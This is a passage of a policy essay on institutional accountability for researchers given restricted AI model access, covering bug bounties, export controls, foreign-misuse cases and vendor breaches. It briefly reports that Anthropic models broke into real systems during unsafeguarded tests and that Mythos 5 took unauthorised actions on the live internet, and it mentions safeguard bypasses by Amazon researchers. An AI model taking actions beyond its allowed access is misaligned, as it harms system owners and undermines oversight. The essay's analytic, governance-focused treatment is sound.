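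*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group of researchers, extended the proposal. It called for standard reports of AI flaws, broader disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a shared way to send each report to every company it concerns. Sharing reports matters because a trick that works on one model often works on others.

### What providers offer now

Providers have moved partway towards these proposals, but mostly for particular kinds of testing. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who look in good faith for security flaws in its websites and systems. The policy excludes adversarial testing of its models, although Anthropic welcomes reports of jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The promise also doesn't guarantee that anyone will keep their account.

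Longpre and colleagues had objected to companies deciding at their own discretion whether researchers acted in good faith. In the May 2026 version of its bug bounty policy, Anthropic still reserved "final and sole discretion" over that decision, but said it would generally presume good faith if researchers followed the guidelines.

OpenAI (2026) launched a bounty programme in March for safety problems such as hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent. The attack has to work at least half the time. The public programme excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI runs private campaigns on some of them. For biology, researchers must state their affiliation when they apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement if accepted. Anthropic similarly gives accepted participants a set of harmful biology questions and pays up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that works across them.

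These programmes give some researchers clear permission to do work that would otherwise look like misuse. The provider still decides who takes part and, if there is a non-disclosure agreement, has some control over what the public learns.

HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for others, published a broader voluntary standard in January. Companies that adopt it agree not to sue good-faith AI researchers, to exempt them from some restrictive terms of service, and to support them if a third party makes a claim against them. Anthropic uses HackerOne's platform but kept its own narrower wording in its May policy.

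A 2023 experiment at the hacking conference DEF CON may be a better model for restricted access. Harrington and Vermeulen describe how several providers supplied versions of their models that wouldn't ban people for inappropriate prompts. The organisers limited the risk by using secure laptops. A provider could similarly give a university a supervised test account, where researchers who ask a dangerous question would be spoken to instead of suspended.

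### Why providers want to keep their discretion

Providers have some good reasons not to promise too much. A company that publishes exactly what triggers a suspension helps attackers stay just below the threshold. Anyone can claim to be a safety researcher, including a competitor collecting a model's answers in order to copy it. Longpre and colleagues recognise that companies will worry about their intellectual property, and that the meaning of good faith may have to change as new risks appear.

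Advocates of a safe harbour argue that it wouldn't protect malicious users, because a later investigation would show that they had broken the rules. This is convincing when someone tricks a model into writing insults, but much less so for a restricted biology model, where the answer itself may be the harm and a later investigation can't undo it. The provider then needs the freedom to act before investigating, as it would with scientists like those Anthropic blocked over possible weapons work.

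None of this justifies letting the provider make the final decision. It can keep the workings of its detector secret and still tell a researcher which requests caused the problem. It can suspend an account immediately and have someone else review the decision the following week. An independent reviewer could sign a confidentiality agreement, as outside testers already do. Cost is a more serious objection to appeals in a programme with thousands of individual users, but a much weaker one when a provider is about to cut off a university.

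### What a fair procedure needs

If the software flags the flu question and several others from the same account, the provider should suspend that account, not the whole university's access, and promptly tell the researcher and a named contact at the university. The notice should give the times of the requests, their type and the term they may have broken. If the provider suspects weapons work, it may have to delay telling the researcher, who could destroy evidence. OpenAI's biology terms give an institution 24 hours to report its own suspicions, but apparently set no deadline for OpenAI to share its suspicions with the institution.

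The university and the provider then need to preserve their records and exchange the relevant ones. The university needs the actual prompts because it can't explain them without seeing them. The provider needs more than an assurance that the researcher is a good colleague. The researcher should also see the evidence and get a chance to explain it, perhaps by showing that someone else had the login at the time.

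The university shouldn't decide the case alone, since it may want to protect a star professor or blame a temporary employee. The provider shouldn't either, because it has already said that something looks wrong and may not want to admit a mistake. A small outside panel that includes a biologist or security specialist would be better for serious cases. Thirty days might be acceptable for a final decision, but a doctoral student who has lost access to a model needs someone to review the suspension within a few days.

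The panel should consider the institution separately from the postdoc. If the postdoc lied convincingly and the university did its reviews, the penalty should apply only to the postdoc. If the laboratory's head ignored a warning, the penalty could extend to that laboratory. The provider should suspend the whole university only if the university's central controls failed. OpenAI already lists milder options for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, including extra monitoring, narrower access and a demand that the customer fix its security.

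When a researcher turns out to be innocent, the provider should restore the account, add the lost time to the access period, remove the flag from the university's record, and correct whatever it told other providers.

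## What can be enforced when the researcher is in another country?

A provider can ask an approved university to explain a suspicious request, and the university will probably answer because it wants to keep its access. Anthropic had no such partner in several cases it made public in September 2026. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes biologists and weapons developers who used Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

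### Five biology cases

In May 2026, Anthropic's safeguards blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to find changes that would help a mosquito-borne virus spread and escape the immune system. Such research can lead to better vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The researchers seemed to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic investigated and found a service that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models, including Claude. Anthropic also describes four other cases.

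| Research | Suspected institutional tie | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus spread and evade immunity | State grant, military institute | Refused the grant requests, but later helped edit the group's research papers |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | A credible institution, not described further | Helped plan experiments and analyse data |
| How relatives of smallpox evade immunity | State-associated disease laboratory | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
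| Venom compounds, partly for painkillers | State-supported research programme | Helped build a catalogue and design software |
| Redesigned toxins, mostly described as therapies | National research programme | Helped with the designs and progress reports |

The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only with Anthropic's weakest models, because the safeguards on the stronger ones block such work. Anthropic thinks the help was mainly clerical. The smallpox-related application is more worrying in one way, because a much stronger model, Opus 5, wrote its hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. The safeguards let it through because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

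Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists meant harm. They may not know what their work is for. The company points out that most of the thousands of people who worked in the Soviet biological weapons programme thought they were doing basic or defensive research. The toxin researcher told Claude to keep descriptions in progress reports vague. This looks suspicious, but scientists also do it to protect unpublished ideas.

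Anthropic banned the accounts. In the first case it also shared its findings with other affected AI companies and government authorities, and worked with partners to take down the networks involved, but the operator returned within days.

Anthropic named no institution or country because it thought identifying the scientists could expose them to harm. This is fair to people who may be innocent, but it also means that nobody outside the company can check its account, and that the institutions avoid the public embarrassment that might make them more careful.

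Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity that it associated with institutions of adversarial states. It found about 35 research efforts, and most were ordinary civilian science.

### The drone swarm

A small team in Russia used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. The team designed the drones to choose targets, including people, and to detonate without a human decision. It ran simulations and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards before Anthropic banned its accounts.

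Anthropic believes the team had ties to a regional university with a research centre associated with the Russian Academy of Sciences. The team claimed to have funding from Russia's Ministry of Defence and two other state bodies, but Anthropic couldn't verify the claim. The company thinks they were freelancers rather than a state entity. They used eight of their nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work.

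It isn't clear what the university did wrong, if anything. It might have commissioned the drones, or it might only have employed one of the team to teach programming. A provider that punished institutions for "ties" of this kind would punish many that knew nothing about the work.

None of these biologists or drone developers had restricted access. They used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which Anthropic offers to the public in supported countries, and no institution had vouched for them. So we can't judge from these cases whether vouching works, though they suggest that some of the most worrying users will never apply for restricted access.

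### Why the threat doesn't reach the institution

The Russian university had no access to lose, and it had promised Anthropic nothing.

The state may also want the work done. Four of the five biology cases involved state funding or a state-associated laboratory. In another case, Anthropic linked a user who built software for attacking air defences to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences. A complaint to the academy would probably not get the user into trouble. Arlen and Kraakman expect an employer to punish misconduct because it harms the employer, but here the employer benefits from it.

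Institutions in other countries may still help identify who misused access if they lose their own access as a result. When UK Biobank cut off Chinese hospitals over the sale of its data, two of them soon identified the people responsible, presumably because they wanted to regain access.

A lawsuit is a poor substitute for that kind of leverage. Suppose a foreign university accepted an indemnity like OpenAI's, and the provider wants to recover $1 million it paid to a hospital. A US judgment is not automatically enforceable abroad, so the provider would have to ask a court in a country where the university has assets to enforce it.

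English courts will usually enforce a US judgment for a fixed sum if the university agreed to be sued in the court that issued it, but a statute bars them from enforcing awards of multiplied damages. Chinese courts have enforced some US judgments since 2017. They generally look for reciprocity from US courts and can refuse on grounds of public policy. The United States signed the 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, which aims to make enforcement easier, but a signature alone doesn't bind it. A public university may also claim state immunity, although many countries don't grant it for commercial contracts.

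Arbitration, in which the parties agree to let a private tribunal decide, is usually a better choice than litigation. More than 170 countries, including China and Russia, have joined the 1958 New York Convention, which requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards with limited exceptions. A provider that contracts with a university in Munich should probably insist on an arbitration clause. The clause would be much less useful against a sanctioned institute in Moscow, because a 2020 Russian law lets sanctioned parties take such disputes to Russian courts anyway.

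Even a good claim may not be worth pursuing. If enforcing a $1 million claim costs $300,000 and has a one in four chance of recovering the money, the provider loses $50,000 on average by trying. It can close the account for almost nothing and without going to court. Access revocation is therefore the main penalty a provider has abroad, and it deters only institutions that have access and value it.

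### Researchers with two employers

Suppose a virologist is a professor at the University of Leeds and runs a second laboratory at an institution in Shenzhen. Leeds vouches for a vaccine project that uses a restricted model, and the virologist then uses the model for something else in Shenzhen. Leeds can dismiss the virologist but can't inspect the Shenzhen laboratory, and the institution that can inspect it never signed an agreement with the provider. If the provider bans Leeds, it punishes the university for something that only the Shenzhen institution could have detected.

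A provider could reduce this problem by asking applicants to list every appointment and funding source, and by approving the work at one named site. US research funders already require much of this disclosure, and a 2022 law bars participants in "malign" foreign talent recruitment programmes from federal research awards. If the virologist hid the Shenzhen post, the provider should blame Leeds only if Leeds failed to make reasonable checks.

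A host institution loses its power over visiting researchers when they leave. If a biologist from Lagos spends six months at a university in Boston, the university can delete the biologist's login on the last day. But the biologist keeps the model's answers, much as John Roth carried project files to China. If someone discovers misuse a year later, only the university in Lagos can question the biologist or look at the laboratory's records.

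Both universities could sign an agreement covering the visit. Boston would be responsible for the login, and Lagos would promise to investigate if the provider later raised a concern. If Lagos refused, the provider could deny access to the next visitor from Lagos. That penalty is mild, but it is probably enough to get a reply, and no one in Boston would lose access.

### Excluding a country or a passport

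A provider that can't hold an institution to account can refuse to serve anyone in that institution's country. This is a crude measure that shuts out many harmless scientists, including most of those behind the 35 research efforts. The reason for it is that the provider can't inspect the laboratory, the courts may not help, and the government may be the customer.

Excluding people by nationality is much harder to defend. If a Chinese citizen works at a university in Boston, the university has signed the terms, controls the login and could lose its own access, so all the usual institutional penalties are available. A foreign government might still pressure the researcher's family, which is a real concern, but it could also pay an American to work for it.

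Suppose 30,000 of the 100,000 approved researchers in the earlier detection example are foreign nationals, and that they are twice as likely as the others to misuse their access. That ratio is invented and fairly pessimistic. Foreign nationals would still account for only four or five of the ten people who misuse a model in a year. Excluding all foreign nationals would shut out about 6,500 people for every misuser removed, and more than half of the misuse would continue.

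### The June 2026 directive

The US government tried excluding users by nationality on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

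The order was a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence for any such access. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

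The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested several of its own and other companies' models and found that weaker ones could do the same.

There may have been another reason. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. Anthropic said nobody had raised the matter with it.

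On 26 June, two weeks after the order, Lutnick partly lifted it, but Fable 5 remained off. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an article by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that he exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. These partners were US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's.

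Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day, while Mythos 5 stayed restricted to approved organisations. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

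Anthropic's main technical change was to train a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, which blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. This change was unrelated to users' nationality, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was unclear what the company had changed to prevent access by foreign nationals. If the danger was the weakness in the safeguards, an American could have exploited it just as easily.

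The order got a quick response, and Commerce may just have used the power it already had. But a rule about nationality was a strange way to get a company to repair a filter.

### Deemed exports

Lutnick's order reached people inside the United States because it covered deemed exports. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign person counts as exporting it to that person's country, as in Roth's case. Under the ordinary rules, permanent residents and people with refugee protection are not foreign persons.

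This makes some sense for a secret engine design, because an engineer who has studied it can take the knowledge home. It fits a model on a company's server less well, because the researcher never gets the weights and most answers have nothing to do with weapons. Hoefer asks what the company is exporting: the weights, the act of running the model, or the ability itself. A particular answer could contain controlled technology, but that would justify controlling that answer, not every conversation.

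The US government had previously taken a narrower view. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department's export agency, BIS, said that export controls did not cover remote use of cloud software if no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown adds that a bill before Congress would give BIS explicit power over remote access, which suggests that it may not have that power now. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority.

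A university would find such a rule very hard to apply. If five of a laboratory's twelve members are foreign nationals, the university would have to keep those five off the model and off any tool that sends requests to the model in the background. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns companies about this indirect use, which could happen through internal software and autonomous agents. An exemption usually lets universities share research they intend to publish, but it generally doesn't cover controlled technology they receive from someone else.

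In recent years, people on temporary visas have made up more than half of US postdocs in science, engineering and health. A laboratory head who needed a restricted model might therefore give foreign postdocs the dull parts of a project, or stop hiring them. The Notre Dame centre similarly turned away some foreign students.

### The cost to allies

Foreign institutions had trouble getting access even after the controls ended. Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos in late May. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the agency was finally testing Mythos 5 in September but did not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released by then. The order caused only part of the delay, because the two sides had also been negotiating over the type and scope of access.

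Anthropic left the UK's AI Security Institute out of testing Mythos 5.1 and hadn't publicly explained why. British officials worried that the decision was part of a wider protectionist shift among US technology companies, according to Kelly, though OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra shortly before.

Later that month, the White House wanted US officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). It had changed its mind by October, when The Straits Times, citing the Telegraph, reported in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) that American developers could again share models with the institute before release.

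As of December 2026, no general nationality rule appears to apply to Fable or Mythos. The US government still has a say over some foreign users because it helps Anthropic review applicants for the highest cyber tier. It has also shown that it can cut off access for all foreign nationals in an afternoon. A hospital in Lyon that wants to rely on a restricted American model for cyber defence therefore has to plan for losing access, even if its staff never break a rule.

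### Trade blacklists

Governments can penalise a foreign institution even if no provider has a contract with it. Organisations on the US Entity List, which include several Chinese universities, need a licence to receive some or all goods, software and technology covered by US export rules. The US government can add an institution if it has reasonable cause to believe the institution threatens US national security or foreign policy, so it doesn't need to win a case in a foreign court.

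In 2020, two universities in Harbin lost their licences for MATLAB, a standard program for engineering calculations, after the US government put them on its Entity List. Losing MATLAB is quite similar to losing access to an AI model. The loss affected students who had nothing to do with weapons, and it prompted calls in China to develop a domestic replacement. There is no good evidence that it changed what the universities' defence researchers did.

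If BIS's old opinions are right that remote access isn't an export, blacklisting a university also wouldn't legally stop a provider from giving it access to a model. A careful provider would still use the list to screen applicants.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has started to regulate remote access to computing power more directly. Its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), published in November, restricts supplies of advanced chips to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters must keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. The rule's threshold is equal to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so it doesn't cover a researcher who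 asks a chatbot questions.

This rule is still a better template than the June letter because it depends on where a company has its headquarters rather than on an employee's nationality, and because BIS published it and invited comments. If a future rule covered AI models in the same way, a Chinese postdoc in Boston could keep working, but a defence institute in Beijing could not buy access through a subsidiary in Singapore.

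### Conditions on research money

Funders can put pressure on some foreign institutions that providers can't. In 2023, the US health department barred the Wuhan Institute of Virology from federal funding for ten years after it failed to hand over laboratory notebooks the NIH had requested. The institute had received no NIH money since 2020, so the ban probably cost it little, and the NIH didn't get the notebooks.

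In January 2025, the department also barred EcoHealth Alliance, the New York non-profit that had passed NIH money to the institute, for five years. That penalty was far more serious because EcoHealth relied heavily on federal grants. A US institution that faced a similar penalty over access to an AI model would have a strong reason to check its foreign partners or to stop working with them.

Canada has a more precise rule. Since 2024, its federal funders have refused grants for sensitive technology research if anyone named on the application is currently affiliated with, or funded by, one of about 100 listed foreign institutions. The rule applies regardless of citizenship, so it excludes a Canadian with a second post at a listed institute but not a Chinese citizen in Toronto with no such tie. It handles dual affiliations much better than a nationality rule does, though it relies on researchers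 to disclose their affiliations truthfully.

AI providers could ask the same question on their application forms. They would need to update the list often and let institutions challenge their place on it, since a mistake could isolate a whole university.

### Vetting by more than one government

A government can investigate its own researchers in ways that a foreign company can't. German police can search a laboratory in Munich if they suspect a crime, while an American provider can only ask the laboratory to cooperate. If allied governments agreed on common checks for access to restricted models, the researcher's home government could confirm that the person and the institution were genuine, and promise to investigate suspected misuse.

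Parts of such a system already exist. Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme requires many foreign nationals to get government clearance before they study or research certain sensitive subjects. The scheme still depends partly on nationality, because it exempts citizens of the EU, the United States and several other allies. But officials consider each applicant and project instead of refusing everyone from a country.

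Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* reports that Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to go further and give Australia and the other countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance priority access to American models. Country-wide priority wouldn't show which laboratories are safe, so a joint scheme would still need to check institutions, and in less time than it took ENISA to get access.

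Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act is a working example of cross-border vetting, although it covers data from online platforms rather than AI models. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to share internal data with vetted researchers who study the risks these services pose to society.

A sociologist in Berlin who wants data from a platform whose European headquarters is in Dublin can apply through the German regulator. That regulator makes an initial assessment, and the Irish regulator then decides. The applicant must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work. They must also show that they can protect the data, that they need it for the project, and that they will publish the results free of charge.

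The platform has 15 days to ask the regulator to change the request, for example because sharing the data would create a serious security weakness, but it can't simply refuse. If the researcher later stops meeting the conditions, the regulator must end the access, but it has to hear the researcher's side first. OpenAI's biology terms don't promise researchers that chance to respond.

Article 40 doesn't give anyone a right to an AI model with fewer safeguards. Even if the EU treats a chatbot as a large search engine, a vetted researcher could request only data about the chatbot's risks. A right of access makes more sense for a platform's records than for a model that might help someone build a weapon, so an AI provider should remain able to refuse applicants. The useful part of Article 40 is its procedure, in which a regulator near the researcher checks the application and someone other than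 the company decides whether to end access.

The full system has operated only since October 2025, so it is too early to know how well regulators handle misuse. It also penalizes the researcher rather than the university, though a university that mishandles personal data can face a separate fine under EU privacy law.

The Berlin and Dublin regulators can cooperate because they apply the same law and answer to the same courts. Britain, Japan or Australia could join a similar arrangement by agreement. Russia is unlikely to let a foreign regulator question its universities about drones. For a team like the one Anthropic found, a provider can therefore do little more than close each account as it appears and tell other companies what to look for.

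## Do institutional sanctions work on companies and contractors?

A company can usually discipline a researcher more easily than a university can, because it can take back the researcher's laptop and dismiss them on the same day. But companies also pass work to contractors, and the best-known breach of a restricted model so far began with someone who worked for a contractor.

### The Mythos Preview incident

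Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but limited access to selected organisations because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced.

One of the people who accessed Claude Mythos without authorization worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The group combined that person's access with technical details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training company. Bloomberg's report relied on one anonymous source, but Bloomberg also saw screenshots and a live demonstration.

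On 22 April, Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one of its vendors and had detected no breach beyond that vendor's environment, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. It doesn't appear to have published its findings or named the vendor. A June story on techyes, an obscure news site, reported that the group had access for two weeks before Anthropic discovered the breach and cut the group off. Bloomberg's article came out exactly two weeks after the launch, so Anthropic may have learned about the group from journalists. No penalty for the contractor or the worker seems to have become public.

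The person who spoke to Bloomberg, apparently the contractor's worker, asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quoted a passage in which the person said the group wanted to play with new models, not cause havoc. The group avoided cybersecurity tasks and built simple websites, partly so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. Fear of punishment may therefore have made the misuse milder without stopping it, and the milder use was also harder to detect.

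### Where responsibility got lost

Anthropic had an agreement with the vendor, and the vendor had one with the worker. The worker's friends in the forum presumably had no agreement with either company.

A vendor's worker with permission to evaluate Anthropic's models gained access to one that the company was withholding from almost everybody. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* attributed this to a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the vendor's controls. Anthropic could blame the vendor for supervising its worker badly, the vendor could blame Anthropic for giving the account too much access, and both may be right.

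The vendor's leverage over the worker is also unclear. The Next Web described the person as a current employee of the contractor, while the Bloomberg passage on Slashdot mentions contract work for a company. Someone who takes short contracts from several firms loses little if one of them ends the relationship. A court probably wouldn't find the vendor vicariously liable either, since sharing a model with hobbyists isn't part of evaluating it.

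Bloomberg withheld the vendor's name for security reasons, so the vendor avoided public embarrassment. Other AI companies that use the vendor may not know to check its controls.

Mercor, whose name did become public, fared much worse after its own data breach. Meta paused its contracts with the company, and people whose personal information had leaked filed class actions, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. Customers can therefore punish a contractor quickly, without going to court, if they know who it is. But Mercor was punished for losing data, which its customers may care about more than a worker's misuse of someone else's model. The hackers got in through an open-source tool that Mercor used, so even Mercor could blame someone further down the supply chain.

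Anthropic had another problem with an outside partner a few months later. A misconfigured third-party test environment let its models break into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests run without the usual safeguards. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that Anthropic eventually found four such tests, all built by the same partner.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security as well as the models' own behaviour, and described changes to its practices. It doesn't appear to have announced a penalty for the partner. This may be fair, because Anthropic chose to run the models without safeguards and could have checked that the environment was sealed.

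The UK's AI Security Institute reported a similar incident on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. The institute was later excluded from testing Mythos 5.1. Anthropic hasn't explained why, so other evaluators can't tell whether the exclusion was a penalty or, if it was, what they should avoid doing.

Even strict penalties might not have kept Mythos Preview secret for long. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, a corporate security chief, who thought a leak was bound to happen and estimated that thousands of people at the approved companies had access. If 3,000 people each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing their access in a year, the chance that at least one of them did would be about 95% (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰).

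### RUSI's division of the work

In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) try to settle who should do what when a provider lets outsiders evaluate a model. They wrote the report for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, after three workshops in late 2025. They drew on 39 experts from AI companies, evaluation firms, government and civil society. Google, which develops frontier models, supported the project.

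Hurel and colleagues list technical, procedural and contractual controls for each of seven risks, making 21 groups of controls. They assign eight groups to the developer and 13 to the developer and the evaluator jointly, but none to the evaluator alone. Two of the seven risks are especially relevant to the Mythos incident.

| Risk | Developer's job | Joint job |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals or shares a login | Multi-factor authentication, hardware security keys, no more access than the work needs | Security training, monitoring for unusual use, a security assessment before access, notice of breaches |
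| Access continues after it should have ended | Logins that expire automatically | Regular checks of who has access, a procedure for people who leave, time limits in the contract, a search for dormant accounts |

Giving the developer the technical controls makes sense because it runs the system. But joint responsibility is a poor basis for punishing anyone, because if the evaluator and the developer are both supposed to revoke access when people leave, each can say it was waiting for the other.

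A contract could divide the job of removing a former worker's access more precisely. The evaluator knows when a worker leaves, so it could promise to tell the developer within a day. The developer controls the account, so it could promise to close it within another day. If the login still worked a month later, the dated messages would show which of them had missed its deadline.

Automatic expiry closes the logins of departed workers when a vendor forgets to report that they have left. Suppose a vendor has 200 workers on three-month contracts, so 800 people leave each year, and it forgets to report 2% of them. Without expiry, 16 forgotten logins would build up every year. If every login expired after 30 days unless the vendor renewed it, only about one forgotten login would be open at any time. This works only if the vendor checks who still works there before renewing.

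An expiry date might not have prevented the Mythos incident, because the worker's contract may still have been running. Limiting the account to the models the worker was evaluating would probably have helped more. An expiry date also doesn't help if outsiders receive the model itself. Hurel and colleagues mention Meta's LLaMA, which was shared with approved researchers in 2023 and then leaked in full on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network.

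Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence behind their framework is fairly thin, describing their risk ratings as indicative and some of the threats as hypothetical. Their example of access that lasts too long is actually a folder that an Anthropic contractor left open to the public. Most of their controls aim to prevent incidents, and they say much less about what an evaluator should lose after causing one.

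### How companies differ from universities

A company can enforce most of these controls more easily than a university. It owns the devices and can monitor their use. In most of the United States it can dismiss an employee without giving a reason, while a university may need months to dismiss a tenured professor. A security firm that loses access to a model its competitors can still use could also start losing clients within weeks.

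But a company has more ways to keep misuse secret. Its employees usually sign confidentiality agreements, and someone who reports a colleague to an AI provider may have to reveal a client's secrets. US trade secret law protects people who confidentially report a suspected crime to the government or a lawyer, but it doesn't give the same protection to someone who tells an AI provider. Outsiders also have some chance of noticing a strange academic project because academics want to publish, while a company may never publish anything.

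Confidentiality also limits what the provider sees. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system for business customers that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. This seems a reasonable compromise for a bank or drug company that wouldn't let Anthropic keep its requests, although a wrongly flagged employee would still have no record to cite in their defense.

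Most companies outside medicine have no ethics board. Having one would be of limited help, because university boards mainly protect research participants, and Minnesota's board cleared the Linux experiment. For a restricted biology model, a biosafety committee would be more useful. Some biotechnology companies already have one, and a provider could require one.

### Would a provider punish a large customer?

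Suppose a company spends $50 million a year on a provider's models, and one of its engineers uses a restricted model to break into a hospital's network. Banning the company could cost the provider all of that revenue, while banning a university laboratory that uses free credits would cost it almost nothing. The provider has even more reason to hesitate if the company owns part of it or rents it the servers that run its models.

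Little public evidence shows how AI providers handle this conflict. SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, invested $100 million in Anthropic in 2023 and later received access to Mythos. In June 2026 the White House asked Anthropic to revoke that access, and Anthropic complied immediately, according to sources in WIRED's *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy* (2026). At about the same time, SK Telecom's chief executive disclosed a further investment in Anthropic, according to Telecompaper's *SKT makes additional investment in Anthropic to support AI collaboration*.

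SK Telecom's investment in Anthropic therefore didn't protect it. But the case shows only that Anthropic will cut off an investor when the government asks. The government was reportedly worried about SK Telecom's ties to China, and nobody seems to have accused the company of misusing the model. The ties may have been minor, since Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* mentions one remaining Chinese investment worth roughly $17 million.

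Amazon is a more powerful partner because it is Anthropic's largest investor, with a stake of about $13 billion, and a leading cloud company. The June directive came a day after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told senior US officials how the company's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Anthropic thought the bypass was narrow.

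There is no sign that Anthropic suspended Amazon's accounts over the tests, although it has suspended independent researchers doing public interest work. This is weak evidence of favouritism, because Amazon may have had permission, and according to one report the government had asked for Amazon's feedback. The episode is stronger evidence that a large partner can seriously damage a provider, which gives the provider another reason to treat it leniently.

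Better evidence that companies spare valuable partners comes from a case against Facebook. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that how severely and quickly Facebook punished app developers for breaking its rules depended partly on the financial benefit it expected from them. Facebook settled the whole case, which also covered many other privacy failures, for $5 billion without admitting the allegations.

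AI providers have the same kind of discretion Facebook had, though they may fear a weapons scandal more than Facebook feared a privacy scandal. OpenAI's biology terms let it take any action it thinks necessary, so it can also choose to do very little. A provider could reduce suspicion about how it uses this discretion by publishing how many companies and universities it suspends each year, for what type of misuse and for how long, without naming them.

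### Aleksandr Kogan's two jobs

The FTC began its investigation after a scandal over Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge who also ran the company Global Science Research. In 2014 the company collected data through a personality quiz app on Facebook. About 270,000 people installed the app, but it also gathered information about their friends, and Facebook later estimated that it might have affected up to 87 million people. Kogan's company broke Facebook's rules by passing data to an affiliate of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

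Facebook learned about this from a *Guardian* article in December 2015. It removed the app and demanded that Kogan and Cambridge Analytica delete the data, but it accepted their written assurances and didn't inspect their computers. It didn't suspend either until March 2018, a day before newspapers published a whistleblower's account. Mark Zuckerberg later told Congress that Cambridge Analytica had started advertising on Facebook in late 2015, and that Facebook had made a mistake by not banning it then.

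In 2015 the university's psychology ethics committee refused Kogan permission to use the company's Facebook data in academic research, partly because it doubted that users had properly consented. But the company already had the data, and the committee had no authority over what a private company did with it. The university relied on Kogan's assurance that the company had used no university data or facilities, and it doesn't appear to have announced any disciplinary action against him.

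Zuckerberg also threatened the university, telling Congress that Facebook needed to find out whether something bad was going on at Cambridge overall and might need to take "stronger action". The university replied that its researchers had openly published work on Facebook data for years, some of it with Facebook employees. Facebook seems never to have imposed a university-wide ban.

Regulators punished the platform far more than the researcher:

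- Facebook paid the $5 billion in the United States and a £500,000 fine in Britain, the most that British law then allowed.
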